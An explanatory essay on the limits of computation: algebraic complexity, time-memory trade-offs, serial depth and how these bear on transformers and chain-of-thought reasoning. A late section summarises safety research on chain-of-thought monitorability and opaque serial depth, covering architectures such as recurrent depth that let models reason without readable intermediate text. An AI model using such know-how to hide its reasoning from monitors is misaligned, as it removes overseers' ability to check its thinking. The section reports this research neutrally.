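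A 13-by-13 matrix has more than six billion of these products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. Yet a computer can find its determinant in fewer than 2,000 operations. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so the computer can turn everything below the diagonal into zeros and then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. The same subtraction changes the permanent, so this method doesn't work for it.

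In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. His conjecture is about *algebraic circuits*, which build a formula through additions and multiplications and can reuse intermediate results. *VP* contains the formulas that such circuits can compute with a polynomial number of operations (provided the number of variables and the highest power also grow only polynomially). *VNP* contains sums of exponentially many terms generated by a formula in VP. The permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP, so VP and VNP differ exactly when the permanent needs more than a polynomial number of operations.

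On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that they differ. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound for an n-by-n permanent as at least 2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. If c is 1, this equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). That power grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds any polynomial. But the power grows slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it reaches 3 only when the matrix has about 134 million rows.

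The best known methods for computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix take about 2ⁿ steps. For a 100-by-100 matrix, a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years, and a machine a million times faster would still need about 40 million. The proof does not show that these times are unavoidable, because a method far faster than 2ⁿ could still exist without being polynomial.

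It doesn't settle P versus NP either. Real computers can look at the individual bits of a number and use AND, OR and NOT on them, and nobody has shown that this wouldn't help compute the permanent. Fortnow gives an example of how different Boolean and algebraic computation can be. Deciding whether some input makes a simple logical formula true is NP-complete, but a randomised method can quickly decide whether an algebraic circuit ever outputs anything but zero.

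### Ordinary cases and good-enough answers

P and NP are defined by the hardest cases of each size. People who plan deliveries or design chips rarely face those cases, and they rarely need the best possible answer. If so, exponential growth may matter much less in practice than in theory. Fortnow leans toward this view in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), where he remarks that fewer and fewer real-world problems still need P = NP, apart from breaking codes.

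His best evidence is the practical satisfiability solver, a program for 3-SAT and similar problems. Most of these solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*. The solver guesses a value for one variable and follows the consequences until it reaches a contradiction. It then works out which guesses caused the contradiction, adds a condition that rules out that combination, and goes back to the guess responsible. One contradiction can eliminate an enormous number of settings. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs, and the solvers often settle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, for which an exhaustive search would be hopeless. Fortnow predicts that the new 3-SAT method will never beat them. Impagliazzo likewise told AFP, in an interview carried in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the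 field.

But these solvers still face exponential growth on some problems. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.3 conditions per variable can be too hard for them at several hundred variables. So can a formula stating that 31 pigeons fit into 30 holes with no two sharing a hole. Simple counting shows that this is impossible, but the solvers' basic form of reasoning provides no way to count. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that such reasoning needs exponentially many steps as the number of pigeons grows. Extra speed therefore lets these solvers handle only a few more pigeons, and a solver that can count doesn't need it.

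So the success of solvers supports the objection for formulas with the kind of structure that chip designs have, and that success comes mainly from their methods. Nobody knows in general how often truly hard problems are hard, if such problems exist, a question that Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) mentions.

The Swedish tour is good evidence that near-perfect answers can come much sooner than perfect ones. By June 2003, three months after Helsgaun found his route of 855,597 units, researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a difference of less than a hundredth of one percent. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004, and a delivery company would have had no reason to wait for that proof.

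For some problems, a polynomial-time method guarantees a reasonable answer. If going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third, a method from 1976 always finds a round trip through all the cities that is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. In 2020 researchers improved the guarantee by 1 part in 10³⁶, the first proof that 1.5 was not the limit.

Other problems have a limit, and a proof that an OpenAI model produced in October 2026 shows where it lies for many of them. The *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns equations such as x − y = 3, where the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each equation links two variables, so choosing one fixes the other. If all the equations can be true together, the problem is easy, because you can pick a value for one variable, follow the links, and try another value if they clash.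 But suppose the best solution satisfies only 99 percent of the equations. According to the conjecture, if the numbers wrap around at a large enough value, finding a solution that satisfies even 1 percent is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

The consequences are easiest to see in *Max-Cut*, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Assigning each point by a coin toss cuts half the links on average. A polynomial-time method from the 1990s always cuts at least about 87.8 percent as many links as the best possible division. The proof implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the unique games conjecture for years, noted that OpenAI also proved the Max-Cut limit directly, without using the conjecture.

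This weakens the claim that good-enough answers are always easy to get. If P and NP differ, no polynomial method can guarantee a cut at least 90 percent as large as the best one, and running a method that guarantees 87.8 percent on a faster machine does not raise its guarantee. But this result, too, concerns worst cases, and on an ordinary network a good program may well find a cut much closer to the best one. The objection is therefore strongest for people such as delivery companies, who have ordinary problems and accept imperfect answers, and weakest when somebody has chosen the problem to be hard, as the designers of codes do.

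In chess, looking even slightly further ahead can be enough to win. A position has about 35 legal moves on average, so examining every line one move further (counting each side's move separately) multiplies the work by about 35. Having a year instead of a minute therefore lets the chess beginner look less than four moves further ahead. Good chess programs skip lines that cannot affect the choice, which at best reduces the factor to about six. With that factor, a thousandfold speed-up lets them look nearly four moves further ahead.

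Looking only four moves further ahead can still give a program a large advantage over an otherwise identical one. A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 70 rating points, though very strong programs gain less. With a 60-point advantage, a program scores about 59 percent against its slower copy. If that gain held up through ten doublings, the program would be about a thousand times faster and would score about 97 percent against the original.

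A better method can beat even a large advantage in speed. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second on special hardware. Today's best free programs examine far fewer on a laptop and play much better, because they evaluate each position more accurately and spend less time searching bad lines.

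## What a small memory rules out, and what patience can recover

Running a machine faster or for longer gives it more steps. Its memory limits how many of those steps are useful, because a machine with a small memory soon runs out of new states.

### When a machine must repeat itself

A machine with b bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵇ different states, provided that b counts everything inside it that can change, including its place in its program. If it receives no new input and does nothing at random, its current state determines what it does next, so once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same sequence forever. Unless it finishes first, this must happen within 2ᵇ steps, because by then it has run out of new states. If it hasn't finished a task within 2ᵇ steps, it never will, however long it runs.

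At a billion steps a second, a machine with 20 bits must repeat one of its 1,048,576 states within about a millisecond. A machine with 100 bits could run for 40 trillion years before repeating. A simple counter lasts that long because it passes through every state. But if each state's successor were chosen at random, the machine would typically repeat after about the square root of the number of states, which takes about 16 days for 100 bits. Repeats come early for the same reason that two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday.

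The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that a mind of fixed capacity cannot live for ever, because within a few millennia it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. Taken literally, this timescale is far too short. At a billion steps a second, a machine has to repeat itself within 5,000 years only if it has 67 bits or fewer, about enough to store eight letters of text. With a thousand bits, even the randomly wired machine would typically run for more than 10¹³⁰ years before repeating itself. A human brain holds far more than a thousand bits and keeps receiving new input, so it need never repeat itself exactly.

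Vinge may have meant something looser. A mind whose memory is full must forget something old for each new thing it stores, so it could keep rediscovering the same ideas and telling the same stories without ever returning to exactly the same state. That seems plausible, but we can't determine by counting states whether this repetition would begin after a thousand years or a million.

### Matching two strings

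A small memory limits a machine much more when it can read its input only once. Suppose a machine reads a string of n bits and then a second string of n bits, seeing each bit once, and must always decide correctly whether they match. It needs at least n bits of memory, however fast it runs.

The proof uses the pigeonhole principle: 31 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 30. There are 2ⁿ possible first strings, but a machine with fewer than n bits of memory has fewer than 2ⁿ states, so at least two different first strings, A and B, leave it in the same state. Now let the second string be A. Because the machine is in the same state whether it first read A or B, it gives the same answer in both cases. The correct answer is "match" after A and "no match" after B, so the machine is wrong in one of them. This holds for any number of steps, so a machine that spent a billion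 years on each bit would still fail.

This limit holds only if the machine must never be wrong. A machine that tolerates rare errors can treat each string as a long binary number and keep only the remainder after dividing it by a randomly chosen prime. Equal strings always leave the same remainder, so the machine errs only when two different strings happen to leave the same one. For strings of a million bits and a random prime below 2⁴⁰, the chance of this is less than 1 in 30,000. The machine then needs a few hundred bits of memory instead of a million.

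If the machine can reread the strings, it needs very little memory even to guarantee a correct answer. It compares the first bit of each string, then the second bit of each, and so on, and has to store little more than its position, which takes only 20 bits for a million-bit string.

The price is time. Suppose the two strings lie end to end on a tape, and the machine moves one place per step. Each comparison then takes a trip of a million places and another trip back, so the job takes about 2 trillion steps instead of 2 million. At a billion steps a second, that is about half an hour instead of two milliseconds. If the machine can carry 1,000 bits on each trip, the half hour shrinks to two seconds. In general, carrying k bits at a time takes about 2n²/k steps, so doubling the memory halves the time. (A computer that can jump straight to any position avoids the trips and loses almost nothing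 by having a small memory.)

### Storing results or working them out again

Theorists call this kind of exchange a *time-memory trade-off*. Often the choice is between storing a result and recomputing it each time it is needed.

The 2^(n/2) method for subset sum relies on storing results. With 60 numbers, trying every selection to see whether it adds up to the target takes 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 36 years at a billion steps a second. A machine with more memory can split the numbers into two groups of 30 and store every sum the first group can produce, about a billion of them. For each sum from the second group, it then checks whether the amount still needed to reach the target is stored. If each lookup takes about ten steps, the whole job takes about 20 seconds. Storing the sums helps as much as making the original machine more than 50 million times faster.

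If the machine has room for only a million sums, it can store the sums for 20 of the numbers, but it then has to check about a trillion selections of the other 40 against them, which takes about three hours. Between these sizes, doubling the number of stored sums roughly halves the time.

### Williams's theorem

Those examples depend on the particular problem. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved a result about computation in general. It concerns the *multitape Turing machine*, a simple theoretical model of a computer that has fixed rules and several tapes. At each step, the machine reads and writes one cell on each tape and moves by at most one cell. Ryan Williams, a theorist at MIT, showed that whatever such a machine can do in t steps, a machine can also do with a memory of only about

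√(t · log t)

A computation of t steps can use at most about t cells on each tape. In the 1970s John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant reduced the memory to about t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, their method needs 25 billion cells and Williams's needs about 6 million. Most theorists had long assumed that a saving this large was impossible, and Williams also found the result very surprising. Lance Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity at the time that the underlying difference is that a computer can reuse memory but not time.

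The proof begins by cutting the computation into blocks of b steps. During one block, the machine can touch only about b cells on each tape. How a block ends therefore depends only on how a few earlier blocks ended, namely the one just before it and those that last used the same stretches of tape. Those blocks depend on still earlier ones, which gives a tree with the final block at its root and up to about t/b levels below. The obvious way to evaluate the tree keeps b bits at every level, which can total about (t/b) × b = t bits, so it saves no memory.

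In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way for all the levels to share the same stretch of memory, even while it is full of values that other levels still need. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose two cells hold numbers p and q that the machine must not lose, and it wants to multiply two other numbers, x and y. It adds x to the first cell and y to the second, and later subtracts them again. Along the way, it adds the product of the two cells to a running total at two moments and subtracts it at two others:

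(p + x)(q + y) − (p + x)q − p(q + y) + pq = xy

The old values cancel, and both cells end up as they began. But the machine has to compute x and y twice each, once to add and once to subtract. If x and y are themselves products that it computes in the same way, it has to compute their factors four times each, and the count doubles with each further level of the tree. The time therefore grows exponentially with the number of levels.

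Cook and Mertz's full method needs about b + (t/b) · log b of memory, where b is the block length. The first term is the shared workspace, and the second is the memory used to track the position in the tree. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second, and the two are roughly equal when b is about √(t · log t).

Williams's method saves memory but takes an enormous amount of time. Williams notes that even one calculation at one point in the tree takes a number of steps exponential in b. The finite-state argument also limits the number of steps, because a machine that finishes cannot take more steps than it has states. For a computation of a million steps, which our billion-step machine finishes in a millisecond, the method reduces the memory from as many as a million cells to about 4,500. If we again leave out constant factors, the step count rises to a number with more than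 1,300 digits. The theorem therefore shows what an agent with a small memory and no deadline could do, but no real agent has that much time.

It might be possible to give up some of the memory saving in return for a reasonable running time. Williams raises this question but does not answer it. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) shows a similar trade for evaluating trees, in which using a little more memory reduces the running time to polynomial. But that time is polynomial in the size of the tree, and the trees in Williams's proof have exponentially many branches.

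The theorem also shows that memory can do things that a comparable amount of time cannot, because some problems that need only n cells of memory take nearly n² steps. Suppose, for example, that n^1.9 steps were enough to solve any problem solvable with n cells. Williams's method would then solve them all with only a little more than n^0.95 cells. That is impossible, because theorists proved in 1965 that a machine with sufficiently larger memory can solve problems that a smaller one cannot. Aaronson (2025) points out that if theorists could apply the method repeatedly to its own results, they would prove that polynomial memory solves problems that no polynomial amount of time can.

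It is less clear how far the theorem applies beyond Turing machines. The proof relies on the machine staying near one place on each tape during a block, whereas ordinary computers can jump to any address. The theorem does cover computers whose pattern of jumps is easy to predict. Williams (2026) announced further extensions, joint work with Danil Sibgatullin, in *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*.

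Reducing memory is harder for machines that toss coins, because a machine that repeats part of its work needs the same tosses again, and storing them uses up the memory that repeating the work was meant to save. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reduces the memory such machines need for t steps to about t/√(log t), using the method behind the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. For a trillion steps, this cuts memory by a factor of about six, compared with about 160,000 for machines without coins.

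Williams's bound was still the best known in August 2026, according to the problem list *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*. A preprint had claimed to remove the logarithm, but its author acknowledged an error and withdrew it in January. Nobody has proved that a much larger saving is impossible.

### Learning from examples that go past once

Williams's machine can repeat its work because its input stays available, but a learner often cannot, since it may see each example only once.

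In the *parity learning* problem, a learner has to find a secret string of n bits from examples. Each example gives a random set of positions and whether the secret has an odd or even number of 1s in those positions. If the secret is 1011 and the example gives the first three positions, the answer is "even".

Each example is an equation, so a learner can collect slightly more than n of them and solve for the unknowns as in school algebra. This requires storing about n equations of about n bits each. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) puts the memory needed at (n + 1)² bits. A learner with room for little more than n bits can instead store one guess, check it against new examples and try the next guess when an example contradicts it, but this may take about 2ⁿ guesses.

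Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Stefan Wager conjectured that there is no much better method in between. Ran Raz proved it in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016), showing that any learner whose memory is below a certain fixed fraction of n² needs exponentially many examples, even to learn the secret approximately. For a secret of 1,000 bits, the algebraic method needs about 125 kilobytes and little more than a thousand examples. A learner with far less memory would need an astronomical number. In subset sum, less memory meant proportionally more time, but here the number of examples needed jumps when memory falls below the threshold.

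Extra speed doesn't help unless the examples also arrive faster, because the learner is short of examples, not steps. Going over the same examples a second time doesn't help much either. Sumegha Garg, Raz and Avishay Tal showed in 2019 that a learner with two passes and a memory well below n^1.5 still needs at least about 2^√n examples. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) extends Raz's full result to any fixed number of passes.

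However, a learner that can reread the equations without limit, because they are stored outside its memory, can solve them with a working memory of only about (log n)² bits, though slowly. Patience can therefore make up for a small memory here only if something outside the learner keeps the examples.

Parity is unusually hard because a guess that gets most of the secret right still predicts the next answer no better than chance. In problems where a partly correct guess does beat chance, a learner can discard the examples, keep only the guess and improve it gradually.

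### How many variables people can relate at once

People have a limited memory too, and psychologists have measured one part of it by testing how many variables a person can relate to each other at once. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Graeme Halford and colleagues, tested this using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, coffee might improve alertness more in the morning than in the evening, which is a two-way interaction between coffee and time of day. If that difference is larger for people who slept badly, the interaction is three-way. If bad sleep increases the difference more in older people than in younger ones, it is four-way.

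Halford and colleagues chose interactions because people usually get around the limit by splitting a problem into smaller tasks, and interactions are hard to split. Their participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland (2005). In each problem, participants had to complete a partial description of an interaction so that it matched a set of bar graphs. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, people did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that most people cannot represent relations among more than four variables.

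Thirty academics are a small and unusual sample, though academics probably find graphs easier than most people do. A more serious doubt is that part of the difficulty may come from finding the right bars. If every variable has two values, the number of bars doubles with each added variable, from 16 for a four-way interaction to 32 for a five-way interaction. Ali and Peebles (2012), in *Gestalt laws of perceptual organisation and graph comprehension*, note that people interpret even two-way interactions differently in bar graphs and line graphs. The exact limit may therefore depend on how the experimenter draws the problem.

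Writing things down can overcome the limit, but only with a suitable method. The participants already had the data in front of them, so remembering the bars was not the main difficulty. For a five-way interaction, a person can write down the heights of the 32 bars and subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences. Subtracting those in pairs gives eight, then four, two and finally one, which measures the interaction. This takes 31 subtractions of only two numbers each, so someone who could not grasp the interaction at a glance can still find its size and direction in a few minutes. With unlimited paper and time, a person following rules can in principle carry out any calculation that a computer can.

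This is a time-memory trade-off like that of the string-matching machine, with paper in place of the tape. But someone still has to think of doing the subtractions. And even after calculating that the fifth variable strengthens the interaction, they may be unable to picture what that means for all five variables at once.

People also make room in memory by treating several things as one. A driver thinks of speed as a single quantity rather than a relation between distance and time, and so can keep other quantities in mind. But the driver can't examine that relation without unpacking speed into distance and time again.

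### Portia's detours

Portia is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and have brains small enough to fit on the head of a pin. Popular accounts often say that Portia makes up for its small brain by planning slowly. The idea came from watching it hunt. Fiona Cross told Inverse how her colleague Robert Jackson saw a Portia meet an orb-weaving spider that shakes intruders out of its web. The Portia went around a tree trunk, climbed above its prey, lowered itself on a line of silk and swung in without touching the web.

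One observation in the wild could be luck, so researchers built detours in the laboratory. *Jumping Spiders Make Predatory Detours Requiring Movement Away From Prey* (Tarsitano and Jackson, 1994) gave the first controlled evidence that jumping spiders will take a route that begins by leading away from the prey, which they could not do by simply walking towards whatever they see. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) later found that spiders on the wrong route gave up more often than spiders on the right one, although neither group could see the lure at that point.

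Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 spider species that belong to the genus *Portia* or are related to it. Each spider started on top of a tower, where it could see prey across water, which these species avoid. It could stay dry by taking one of two roundabout walkways, but only one led to the prey. After leaving the tower, the spider could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to walk past the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

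Cross and Jackson (2019), in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, tested whether the spiders just had a habit of taking detours. They used one species, *Portia africana*, and sometimes added a causeway that led straight to the lure. When there was a causeway, spiders that had seen prey took it more often, and when there wasn't, they took the detour more often. Spiders that had instead seen pieces of leaf never took the detour.

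These experiments are good evidence that a very small brain can choose a route in advance and remember it after the goal is out of sight. They do not show that the spider works through a long plan. The 2016 choice was between two walkways, so in principle remembering a single bit would be enough. The spider may not even need to compare whole routes. If it follows a walkway with its eyes from the prey back towards itself, and looks away when it meets a gap, it will end up looking mostly at the walkway that leads to the prey.

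Other work suggests that Portia cannot hold much in memory at once. *Arthropod Intelligence* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) also reviews experiments in which a spider sees a scene, loses sight of it, and then finds it changed. When the number of prey changes, Portia appears to distinguish one, two and many, but not to tell larger numbers apart.

The evidence that slowness makes up for the small brain is weaker still. Portia's sharpest eyes see only a narrow patch at a time, so it has to inspect a scene piece by piece and would look slow even if choosing a route took very little computation. An experimenter could test the popular account by hiding the scene after different lengths of time and making some detours longer than others. If patience makes up for the small brain, a longer look should help most on the longest detours.

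## Problems that need steps in sequence

Giving a machine more parts also lets it get through more steps, but only if some of the steps can happen at the same time.

### Work and serial depth

The *work* of a job, written W, is the total number of steps it takes. Its *serial depth*, written D, is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Someone who adds up a million numbers on a calculator keeps a running total, so the 999,999 additions form a single chain. A crowd could instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the 500,000 results in pairs, and so on. The work is the same, but the depth falls from 999,999 to 20, so depth depends on the method as well as the job.

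Suppose a machine has P processors, and each does one step per round. The number of rounds it needs is at most about

W/P + D

To see why, sort the steps into D layers, so that every step needs only results from earlier layers, and let the machine finish each layer before it starts the next. A layer of w steps takes w/P rounds, rounded up, and the rounding adds less than one round per layer. No schedule can take fewer than W/P rounds or fewer than D, so this simple one is never more than twice as slow as the best. (The bound ignores the time that results spend travelling between processors, which can be considerable in a large machine.)

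A wide machine might have 10¹¹ parts that each do 100 steps a second, loosely like a brain, while a narrow machine might have a single part that does a billion steps a second.

| Job | Work (W) | Serial depth (D) | Slow, wide machine | Fast, narrow machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 10¹² | 100 | about 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| Fully serial | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | about 116 days | 1 second |

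The wide machine can do 10,000 times as many steps per second in total as the narrow one, but on the serial job all but one of its parts are idle. The narrow machine's only part is ten million times as fast as any part of the wide one, so the wide machine finishes first only when, on average, more than about ten million of a job's steps can be done at once.

Most real jobs are partly serial. If a fraction s of the work has to run on one processor and the rest divides evenly among P processors, the job speeds up by a factor of

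1 / (s + (1 − s)/P)

This is *Amdahl's law*, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the serial part of a job limits how much parallel machines can speed it up. If 5 percent of the work is serial, a thousand processors make the job 19.6 times faster, and no number of processors can make it 20 times faster. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger jobs, in which the serial part often hardly grows. A film studio with twice the processors can draw each frame in more detail. But Amdahl's law still limits how much faster a particular job can be done.

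### Rule 110

Adding in pairs works because the order of the additions doesn't matter. For some other jobs, nobody has found a comparable rearrangement.

One such problem is predicting *Rule 110*, a *cellular automaton*. It consists of a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update together. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell on its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. Every other cell stays as it is. The problem is to work out from the starting row what a given cell will hold after N updates.

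Only cells within N places can affect the answer, so a direct simulation takes about N² steps. A wide machine can update a whole row at once, but it has to compute the N rows in order. For a million updates, W is about a trillion and D is a million. The wide machine in the table would take nearly three hours, and the narrow one 17 minutes.

Some automata have shortcuts. In Rule 90, a cell becomes a 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is a 1. After 1,024 updates, a cell holds a 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away held a 1 at the start, so you can find its value without computing the rows in between.

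Rule 110 probably has no such shortcut, because its patterns can imitate any computer. A machine can still skip steps by using a lookup table, so Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the only way to find the answer is to simulate every step in turn. A table of all two million patterns of 21 cells can list what the middle cell will hold ten updates later, which lets the machine jump ten rows at a time. To jump 20 rows, it would need a table with about two trillion entries. Width can replace depth here, but the width needed grows exponentially with the number of rows jumped.

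Theorists have proved that the Rule 110 problem is *P-complete*, which means that it is in P and that a parallel machine can quickly translate every other problem in P into it. If polynomially many processors could solve it with a serial depth that grew only as some power of log N, they could do the same for everything in P. The proof required showing that Rule 110 can simulate a computer efficiently. Matthew Cook's original simulation was exponentially slow, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a polynomial one in 2006.

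The standard P-complete problem is to find the output of a given circuit of logic gates for a given input. A circuit can represent any computation, with a few layers of gates for each step, so a general way to evaluate deep circuits in a few rounds would make it possible to skip steps in any computation.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that the existence of inherently serial problems in P is still a conjecture, though a widely believed one. Researchers have looked for fast parallel methods for P-complete problems without success. But the exponential time hypothesis was also widely believed until October 2026. Even if the conjecture is true, it allows large reductions in depth. For example, a method whose depth grew as √N would reduce a million rounds to a thousand.

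### One pass through a transformer

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, by Liu and colleagues, argues that progress on many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning, planning and simulating physical systems, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. A single hard Sudoku is similar, because a roomful of helpers can't finish it much sooner than one person can.

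The hypothesis matters for AI because most language models are *transformers*. A transformer handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it passes all the tokens so far through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer processes them all at once. A longer question adds parallel work to this pass but hardly any serial depth. If a problem's serial depth keeps growing with its size, one pass cannot solve it beyond some size unless the model has an exponentially large store of answers.

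Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how deep a pass can be in Google's Gemma 3 models. They counted simple operations on one or two numbers, with long sums done in pairs. The depth is at most 4,490 steps in the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters, and at most 11,662 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 27 times the parameters, but its limit is only about 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds eight steps to the small model's limit and 20 to the large one's. A cleverer arrangement of the same calculation might be shallower.

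A model can go beyond this limit by writing out its reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so each pass can build on the one before. If the largest Gemma 3 model writes 10,000 tokens, it can perform up to 117 million steps in sequence. But a result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a token, and a choice among Gemma's roughly 262,000 tokens carries at most 18 bits of information.

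Repeating a process does not always add serial depth. A *diffusion model* makes a picture by removing noise over many steps. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if the network that removes the noise has a fixed depth, the model cannot solve an inherently serial problem even with infinitely many steps. The proof does not cover networks that are poorly trained or trained towards a different goal. In practice, image quality stops improving after about 300 steps.

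Liu and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments as practical support. On four sets of mathematics problems, longer chains of reasoning scored higher than a majority vote among shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. In a simulation of a humanoid body learning to move, a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096.

The theory explains such results only loosely, because it concerns problems that grow without limit. A typical school word problem needs two to eight arithmetic steps, which should fit in a single pass through dozens of layers. If a model still does better when it writes the steps down, the reason is probably how it learned arithmetic rather than a proven limit on its depth.

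Liu and colleagues concede that a problem counts as serial because of its worst cases, and that parallel methods may handle most of the cases people meet. Parallel methods may also find approximate answers that are good enough. On problems harder than those in P, the number of steps matters more than their order. The safe with 41 switches is an extreme example, because no test depends on any other. With enough identical safes, a crowd could try every combination at once.

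### Reasoning without writing it down

The depth of a pass limits what a model can do without writing, but models may be far below that limit. Models learn to predict text during *pretraining*, and their *perplexity* is lower when they predict it more accurately. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. Both are concerned with safety, since people can check reasoning more easily when a model writes it down.

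Better prediction does not add layers, so if a model of the same depth solves more problems without writing out intermediate steps, it must be using its layers better, perhaps by recognising answers that it once had to work out, as a chess master does. But models that predict better are often larger, and larger models often have more layers, so the correlation alone cannot show whether they solve more problems because they use their layers better or because they have more of them.

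Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) measured the longest chain of steps between one piece of readable text and the next in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. In models whose parameters anyone can download, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

Newer designs could change that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses *recurrent depth*, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one before the model writes a token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a model that runs through 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. In one independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of its models, including Astra,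 is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A design that carried its internal numbers from one pass to the next, instead of only a token, could raise the depth far more, because its hidden chain of steps could run through the whole length of the text.

### One long chain or many short ones

A model with a fixed amount of test-time computation can use it on one long chain of reasoning, or on many short chains and then choose an answer by voting or by checking which chains worked. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on which it takes exponentially many short chains to match a single long one.

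The model receives a list of links between numbered points, in random order, along with a starting point and two possible destinations. Only one destination can be reached from the starting point, and the model has to identify it. Guessing is right half the time. In the main experiments, the links formed two separate copies of the same network, each a row of junctions. Two paths, one of three links and one of five, led from each junction to the next, and a third path of three links was a dead end.

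Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers to find routes through networks, using a different kind of worked solution for each. One model learned from records of a full search, including wrong turns, another from routes with the dead ends removed, and a third from shortest routes only. On the largest networks, the model trained on full searches wrote a valid route every time. The model trained on routes without dead ends did so in 11.16 percent of cases, and the one trained on shortest routes in 0.0 percent.

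The model trained on shortest routes could not see far enough ahead to tell which path to take, so in effect it guessed. There are three ways out of the first junction and four out of each later one, since the unused path leads backwards. With d junctions, the chance of guessing the shortest route is therefore

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

With five junctions, each attempt has a 1 in 768 chance of success, so about 530 attempts would give an even chance that at least one succeeds. With ten junctions, the chance per attempt is 1 in about 786,000. The length of a full search grows only in proportion to the number of junctions.

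A model can also learn to use longer chains through further training. Mirtaheri and colleagues took the model trained on routes without dead ends and repeatedly retrained it on its own valid answers. On networks with three junctions, its success rate rose from 21.16 to 92.02 percent after four rounds, and its chains became longer.

Three general-purpose models with 32 billion parameters each, tested on a smaller network, needed about a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than chance, partly because they used many of them to describe a plan. Voting among several chains helped only once the individual chains were long enough to work.

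Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their claim to this kind of task. They also found that once a chain is long enough, extra computation is better spent on more attempts than on a longer chain. Their proof of an exponential gap assumes that a model explores a network one point at a time and has access only to that point's neighbours. The experiments fit this assumption, but nobody has proved that transformers are restricted in this way.

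However, finding a route can be done in parallel if workers share their results. They can join neighbouring links in pairs, then join the resulting segments in pairs, and so on, so a route of a million links takes about 20 rounds. The short chains in the experiment could not do this because they never exchanged results. The experiment therefore shows the weakness of many separate attempts, but not of parallel work in general.

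### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, AI agents that exchanged results solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved that it can, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

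Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, or about 100 agent-years in total. They produced about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million per agent, and sent each other 2.7 million messages. No chain of reasoning could have lasted longer than the 88 hours. If a single agent would have needed 100 years, at most about one part in 10,000 of the work was sequential, and the effort is the best evidence so far of what agents working in parallel can do on a hard problem.

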